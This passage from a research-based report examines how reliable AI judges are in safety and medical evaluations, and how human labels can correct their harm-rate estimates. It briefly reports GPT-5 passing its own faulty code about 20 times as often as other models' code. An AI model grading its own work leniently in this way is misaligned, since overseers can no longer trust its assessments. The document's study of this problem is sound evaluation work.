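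Other evidence on favouritism is mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic pattern of it in three leading judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points on HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark, compared with a panel of judges. Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

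Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on computer code, where running the code shows whether it works. GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Yet it was 20 times as likely to pass a failure when the code was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. One plausible reason is that, when judging, it missed the same bugs it had missed when writing the code, in which case hiding which model wrote the code wouldn't help.

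### Suicide risk: a similar rate, different answers

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the judge used in VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They simulated 90 conversations, and three clinicians rated each one on five aspects of safety. The most serious rating was "high potential for harm". GPT-4o, the main judge, rated the same conversations, which gave 1,350 pairs of clinician and judge ratings.

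The judge gave the high-harm rating 21.8% of the time and the clinicians 23.9%, so the judge's overall rate looks nearly right. Its errors in the two directions nearly cancel. It gave a safer rating in 61 pairs (4.5%) where the clinician saw high potential for harm, and did the reverse in 53 pairs (3.9%).

The small percentages understate how much the judge missed, because most of the 1,350 pairs involved no serious harm. Clinicians gave the high-harm rating 322 times, and the judge missed 61 of those, or 19%. The 61 exclude cases where the judge rated an aspect "not relevant", usually because it detected no sign of suicide risk. The published totals imply at least 20 such cases, which brings the misses to at least a quarter of the high-harm ratings.

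The errors also differed by aspect. The figures below are calculated from the reasons that the paper lists for each high-harm rating.

| Aspect of safety | Clinicians: high harm | GPT-4o: high harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detects potential risk | 1.5% | 0% |
| Confirms the risk | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Guides the user to human care | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Supportive conversation | 0.7% | 0% |
| Respects the limits of AI | 13.7% | 3.3% |

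On the last aspect, the judge found only a quarter as much serious harm as the clinicians did. Most of the difference came from chatbots diagnosing users with a mental illness, which clinicians marked in 10% of their ratings and the judge in 1%. A chatbot that often did this would look safer than it is, even though the judge's overall rate was about right.

The overall rate was also close partly because Bentley and colleagues designed the conversations to contain plenty of risk. If clinicians found serious harm in only 1% of conversations, a judge with the same error rates would report it in about 6%.

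Newer judges did not clearly do better. GPT-5.2 caught 90 (85%) of the 106 cases that the clinicians' consensus rated high-harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 (77%). GPT-4o's sensitivity fell between the two. Sonnet nevertheless had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians. Its Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.2. These differences are small enough to be noise.

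The consensus is a fairly reliable reference, since the clinicians' own alpha was 0.77. However, they all worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and trained together on its rules, so outside clinicians might agree less.

### Expert labels and stronger judges

Expert labels can expose mistakes that every judge makes. In the missing-information study, all four judges passed 31 of the labelled answers. The stricter clinician considered 8 of those unsafe, and the more lenient clinician considered 5 unsafe. A fifth judge might have flagged some of these, but that would not have shown which judges were right.

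Pooling the judges didn't reliably help either. Passing an answer when at least two of the four judges passed it gave a kappa of 0.30 against the stricter clinician, compared with 0.55 for Grok alone. Requiring all four to pass it gave 0.56. With 50 answers, the intervals around these figures overlap heavily, so they don't establish which rule is best.

The stronger judge did clearly better only in the prompting study, assuming that Sonnet 5 is stronger than the small GPT-5.4-nano. Sonnet 5's sensitivity in that study is unknown. In the missing-information study, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 caught fewer unsafe answers than Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper mid-tier model. On suicide risk, GPT-5.2 may have caught more serious harm than GPT-4o, but its overall agreement with clinicians was no higher.

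Expert labels can also improve a weaker judge. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 93 physician-scored answers from two difficult diagnostic cases. Its agreement with physicians on other answers of this kind rose from 46% to 61%. That was about twice the agreement of GPT-5 (30%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (28%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% without the extra training.

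## Correcting harm rates with human labels

A developer can keep a weak judge and have people label a sample of the answers it has graded. The sample shows how often the judge misses harmful answers and how often it flags safe ones. The developer can then use these error rates to estimate the true harm rate from the judged one. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how accurate the judge is.

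### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for the judged harm rate *q* for the true rate *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. Subtracting *f* removes the harm rate that the judge would measure for a perfectly safe model, and dividing the remainder by Youden's index undoes the shrinkage.

Suppose a judge flags 26% of a model's 2,000 answers. People have labelled 200 answers from an older test and found 50 harmful and 150 safe. The judge flagged 40 of the harmful ones and 30 of the safe ones, so *s* is 80% and *f* is 20%. The corrected harm rate is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%.

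A quarter of the labelled answers were harmful, far more than 10%, but this does not distort the correction because *s* and *f* are each calculated from only one kind of answer. Lee and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage. In their simulations, the estimate stayed accurate when the labelled sample and the test had very different shares of positive answers, while the other corrections they tried did not.

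The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, and in Yu and colleagues' retrieval study they weren't. Correcting the 3B judge's harm rates for Qwen2.5-7B with its error rates on the 194 labelled answers changes 67.1% to 142% under the baseline prompt, and 35.2% to −15% under the Uncertainty-OK prompt. Limiting these to the possible range gives 100% and 0%, but the human rates were 15% and 8%. The same correction for the 14B judge gives 38% and 9%, which is still far too high for the baseline.

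### Dividing by a small number

Even when the error rates carry over, the division magnifies sampling noise. If *s* and *f* were known exactly, the sampling error of the corrected rate would be the error of *q* divided by Youden's index. This multiplies the error by 5 for the 3B judge, which has an index of 0.20, and by 1.8 for the 14B judge, which has an index of 0.56. Offsetting the added noise would take 25 times as many judged answers with the 3B judge and about 3 times as many with the 14B judge.

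Judged answers are cheap, so this alone would not matter much. The bigger problem is that *s* and *f* are estimates too, and the same division magnifies their errors. If *n* is the number of judged answers, and *m*(harmful) and *m*(safe) are the numbers of labelled answers of each kind, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*(safe) + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*(harmful)] / (*s* − *f*)²

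In the example, this gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in *f*, so judging a million more answers would barely reduce the standard error.

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, they calculate *s* and *f* as if each group of labels contained one extra hit and one extra miss, make a similar adjustment to *q*, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 20%. This range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be very useful. An interval based only on the judge's 26% would have been much narrower and would have missed the true rate.

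They also advise on which answers to label. With an accurate judge, the interval is narrowest when

*m*(safe) / *m*(harmful) ≈ (1/*q* − 1) × √(*f* / (1 − *s*))

so safe answers deserve more labels when harm is rare or when the judge raises many false alarms relative to its misses. A pilot sample, such as 10 answers of each kind, supplies the first estimates of *s* and *f*. In the example, the rule assigns 148 of the 200 labels to safe answers, and the standard error is 5.3 points, compared with 6.3 for an even split. The rule uses the judged rate in place of the true one, which is a poor substitute when the judge is weak. Using the corrected rate of 10% would assign 180 labels to safe answers and reduce the error to 5.0 points. In practice, nobody knows which answers are harmful before labelling them, so a developer can only steer towards such a split.

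### When the judge makes the estimate worse

If people had instead labelled 200 random answers from the model being tested, their labels alone would have given an estimate of 10%, plus or minus about 4 points. That margin is less than half that of the corrected estimate. The judge may therefore be unnecessary when people can label answers from the model being tested.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. A judge that is equally accurate on harmful and safe answers must be more accurate as harm gets rarer. It must be right about 85% of the time if half the answers are harmful, 93% if a tenth are, and 96% if a twentieth are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for beating human labels alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval,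 another set of human preferences.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does badly here because it ignores the harm rate among the labelled answers. Prediction-powered inference uses that rate as its starting point. In its tuned form, the estimate is:

human rate in the sample + λ × (judged rate in all other answers − judged rate in the sample)

If the judge's harm rate is higher on the rest of the answers than on the labelled sample, the sample was probably safer than average by chance, and the estimate rises. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's labels correlate with the human ones. If there is little correlation, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels would give about the same precision as 236 human labels alone.

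Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version, with λ fixed at 1, has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. For harmful-or-safe labels, the tuned version is as precise as the best possible estimator of its kind.

Prediction-powered inference is the better default because it relies on a random sample of the target model's own answers, which a developer can draw. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers and the test, and a developer cannot guarantee this. It is more suitable when the only labels come from another source.

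### One correction for every model

Applying the same *s* and *f* to every model cannot fix a wrong ranking. The corrected gap between two models is the judged gap divided by Youden's index, so the models stay in the same order as long as the estimated index is positive. The only exception is that two models can tie if their corrected rates are both set to 0% or both to 100%. With an *f* of 20%, for example, models with judged rates of 12% and 18% would both get a corrected rate of 0%. The correction also doesn't make the comparison more certain, because the sampling error of the gap grows by the same factor as the gap itself.

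If the judge ranks two models in the wrong order, applying the same correction to both widens the gap between them. In an earlier example, a judge that over-flagged model A reported harm rates of 18.75% for A and 13.5% for B, when the true rates were 5% and 10%. Correcting both with the judge's error rates on B gives 16.2% for A and 10% for B. B's rate is now right, but A's exceeds it by 6.2 percentage points, up from 5.25 before the correction.

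Fiedler measured this effect on the biology questions where two judges had ranked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in the wrong order. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the separate corrections.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
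| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | +13.7 (+4 to +22) |

The shared correction more than doubled Mistral Large's error in the gap, and its interval still excluded zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many labels and were inconclusive, because the judges barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Only the prediction-powered estimate got the direction of the gap right, but it exaggerated the lead about threefold. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction.

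Checking first whether the judge treats the models alike requires labels from every model, which takes much of the labeling effort that a shared correction is meant to avoid. The check can also give false reassurance. On the mathematics questions, neither judge's Youden's index differed clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction widened Mistral Large's false gap from 4.6 points to 8.9.

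### Separate corrections

Correcting each model's harm rate with the judge's error rates for that model can restore the right order. In the example with models A and B, this gives harm rates of exactly 5% and 10% if the error rates are known. But with 200 randomly chosen human labels per model, separate Rogan–Gladen corrections would put the two models in the wrong order about 10% of the time. Human labels alone would do so about 3% of the time, and prediction-powered estimates less than 1% of the time.

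Because of this noise, correction can make a correct ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six Chatbot Arena models by win rate, with and without separate Rogan–Gladen corrections, over 100 random splits of the data. They estimated the error rates from human votes on 10% of the comparisons, except in the last row, where they used 40%.

| Judge | Tau, raw | Tau, corrected | Exact order, raw | Exact order, corrected |
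|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, more labels | 0.95 | 0.97 | 61% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Flash never recovered the human order without correction. Its tau of 0.87 corresponds to a single wrong pair out of 15, so the judge was apparently making the same mistake every time, which is what a correction can fix. GPT-4.1 mostly had the order right, and correcting it with few labels added more noise than it removed bias. With more labels, correction helped GPT-4.1 too. (Its raw ranking did worse in that row because fewer comparisons were left to rank the models with.)

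### Recalibrating individual scores

When a judge gives graded scores, researchers can also correct them by converting each one into the score a person would typically give. A common method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting conversion in which a higher judge score never produces a lower converted score.

Such a conversion can't reverse the order of two answers. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports the same median rho with human scores, 0.494, before and after calibration. But the conversion can reverse the order of two models' average scores. Suppose that on a harm scale from 1 to 5, all of model A's answers score 3, while 60% of model B's score 1 and 40% score 5. A looks more harmful, with an average of 3.0 against 2.6. If people would typically give 1.5 to an answer that the judge scores 3, and agree with the judge about 1s and 5s, the conversion lowers A's average to 1.5 and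 leaves B's at 2.6, so B now looks more harmful.

This reversal is an improvement if the conversion is right for both models. But using a single conversion for all models assumes that a score of 3 means the same thing whichever model wrote the answer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relaxes this assumption by also using the length of the response, since judges often favour longer answers regardless of quality. Adding length made its ranking of systems more accurate, but this approach only corrects for biases that someone has thought to include.

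*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used isotonic regression in a large medical evaluation. Ten models diagnosed patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg, and a jury of three language models scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5. The researchers recalibrated the jury with 330 scores from panels of specialists and reported both raw and recalibrated results. They found that their results were stable regardless of the jury's details.

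The 330 scores were enough to adjust the jury's general strictness but not its treatment of particular models. Answers from 23 models accounted for 300 of the scores, or about 13 per model, and the hospital's own diagnoses accounted for the other 30. The ten models' average scores varied by less than 15%, so a modest bias towards one model's style could have moved that model several places in the ranking without the recalibration revealing it.

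### A limit on the labels saved

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how much any such correction could achieve. They first showed why correction is necessary. Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When they used its answers as the key to score the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the resulting ranking was badly wrong. Llama 3 70B was itself one of the ten, and it scored 100% because it was marked against its own answers.

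With two-option questions, a judge can completely reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and two better models get those 80 right plus 5 and 15 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and the models' wrong answers right, so it gives the first model 95 and the second, better model 85.

A judge that agrees with people on most answers can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 90% of each model's answers, its harm rate for any model could be up to 10 points too high or too low, so only models more than 20 points apart are sure to be in the right order. To be sure of the order of models 2 points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%.

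Dorner and colleagues then proved that *n* human labels combined with unlimited judge labels are worth at most *n*/(1 − *r*²) human labels alone, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's and people's labels on that model's answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, *r*² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

In safety tests, a judge is "no more accurate" than the model if its rate of agreement with people is no higher than the model's share of safe answers. The limit therefore applies whenever calling every answer safe would agree with people at least as often as the judge does. This condition is easy to meet when harm is rare, and it has little to do with which model is more capable. The 14B judge in the retrieval study met it, and by the formula, 100 labels with that judge are worth about 122 without it.

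Even an excellent judge helps less when harmful answers are rare. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, each human label is as informative as 5.6 human labels used alone if 15% of answers are harmful, but only 1.4 if 1% are. Judges are therefore least able to replace human labels for the safest models.

The proof assumes that each label is either harmful or safe, that the answers to label are chosen at random, and that the method is unbiased. Gains can be somewhat larger if people label more of the answers the judge is unsure about, or if the judge's task is much easier than the target model's. But in experiments on MMLU and a conversation benchmark, Dorner and colleagues rarely found gains above a factor of two. With yes-or-no judge labels, gains exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities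 instead, the gain also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B.

The proof also doesn't apply to methods that accept some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate, *s* and *f* together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. It restricts *s* and *f* to ranges calculated from the human labels. For example, if the judge flagged 16 of 20 harmful answers, the method would only allow sensitivities between roughly 67% and 87%. These ranges are 75% intervals, so the true value will quite often lie outside them, which causes the bias, but the estimates vary less when labels are scarce.

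The method modestly reduced the mean squared error, by up to 9% compared with existing methods and by up to 30% when Shen and colleagues also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The method estimates one model's harm rate at a time, so comparing several models reliably still requires human labels for each one's answers.

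### What each option costs

The table shows roughly how many human labels are needed to estimate a harm rate of 15% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It assumes that the number of judged answers is unlimited and that the answers to be labeled are chosen at random. The first two rows use the error rates from the retrieval study, and the third uses those of the excellent judge described above.

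| Judge | Youden's index | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.20 | 8,700 | 192 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.56 | 880 | 160 |
| Invented strong judge | 0.93 | 42 | 35 |
| Human labels only | | 196 | 196 |

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, one set of human labels is enough to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to all of them, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a new sample for each model. With the 14B judge, this pooled correction therefore needs fewer labels when there are six or more models. For ten models, it would need 880 labels instead of 1,600. But it would leave the judge's ranking unchanged, and if the error rates differ between models, the corrected harm rates could also be badly wrong. A developer who only wants a ranking would gain nothing from using the 880 labels for a pooled correction, and would do better to spread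 them across the models.

Switching to a stronger judge without collecting human labels leaves it unknown how large the judge's errors are and whether they differ between models. When labels are collected, a stronger judge always reduces the number needed, but the reduction depends on the correction method and the judges compared. Replacing the 3B judge with the 14B one cuts the number of labels needed for the Rogan–Gladen correction by 90%. With prediction-powered inference, the same change saves only 32 labels per model, because the estimate relies almost entirely on human labels with either judge. Replacing the 14B judge with the strong one saves 125 labels per model under that method.
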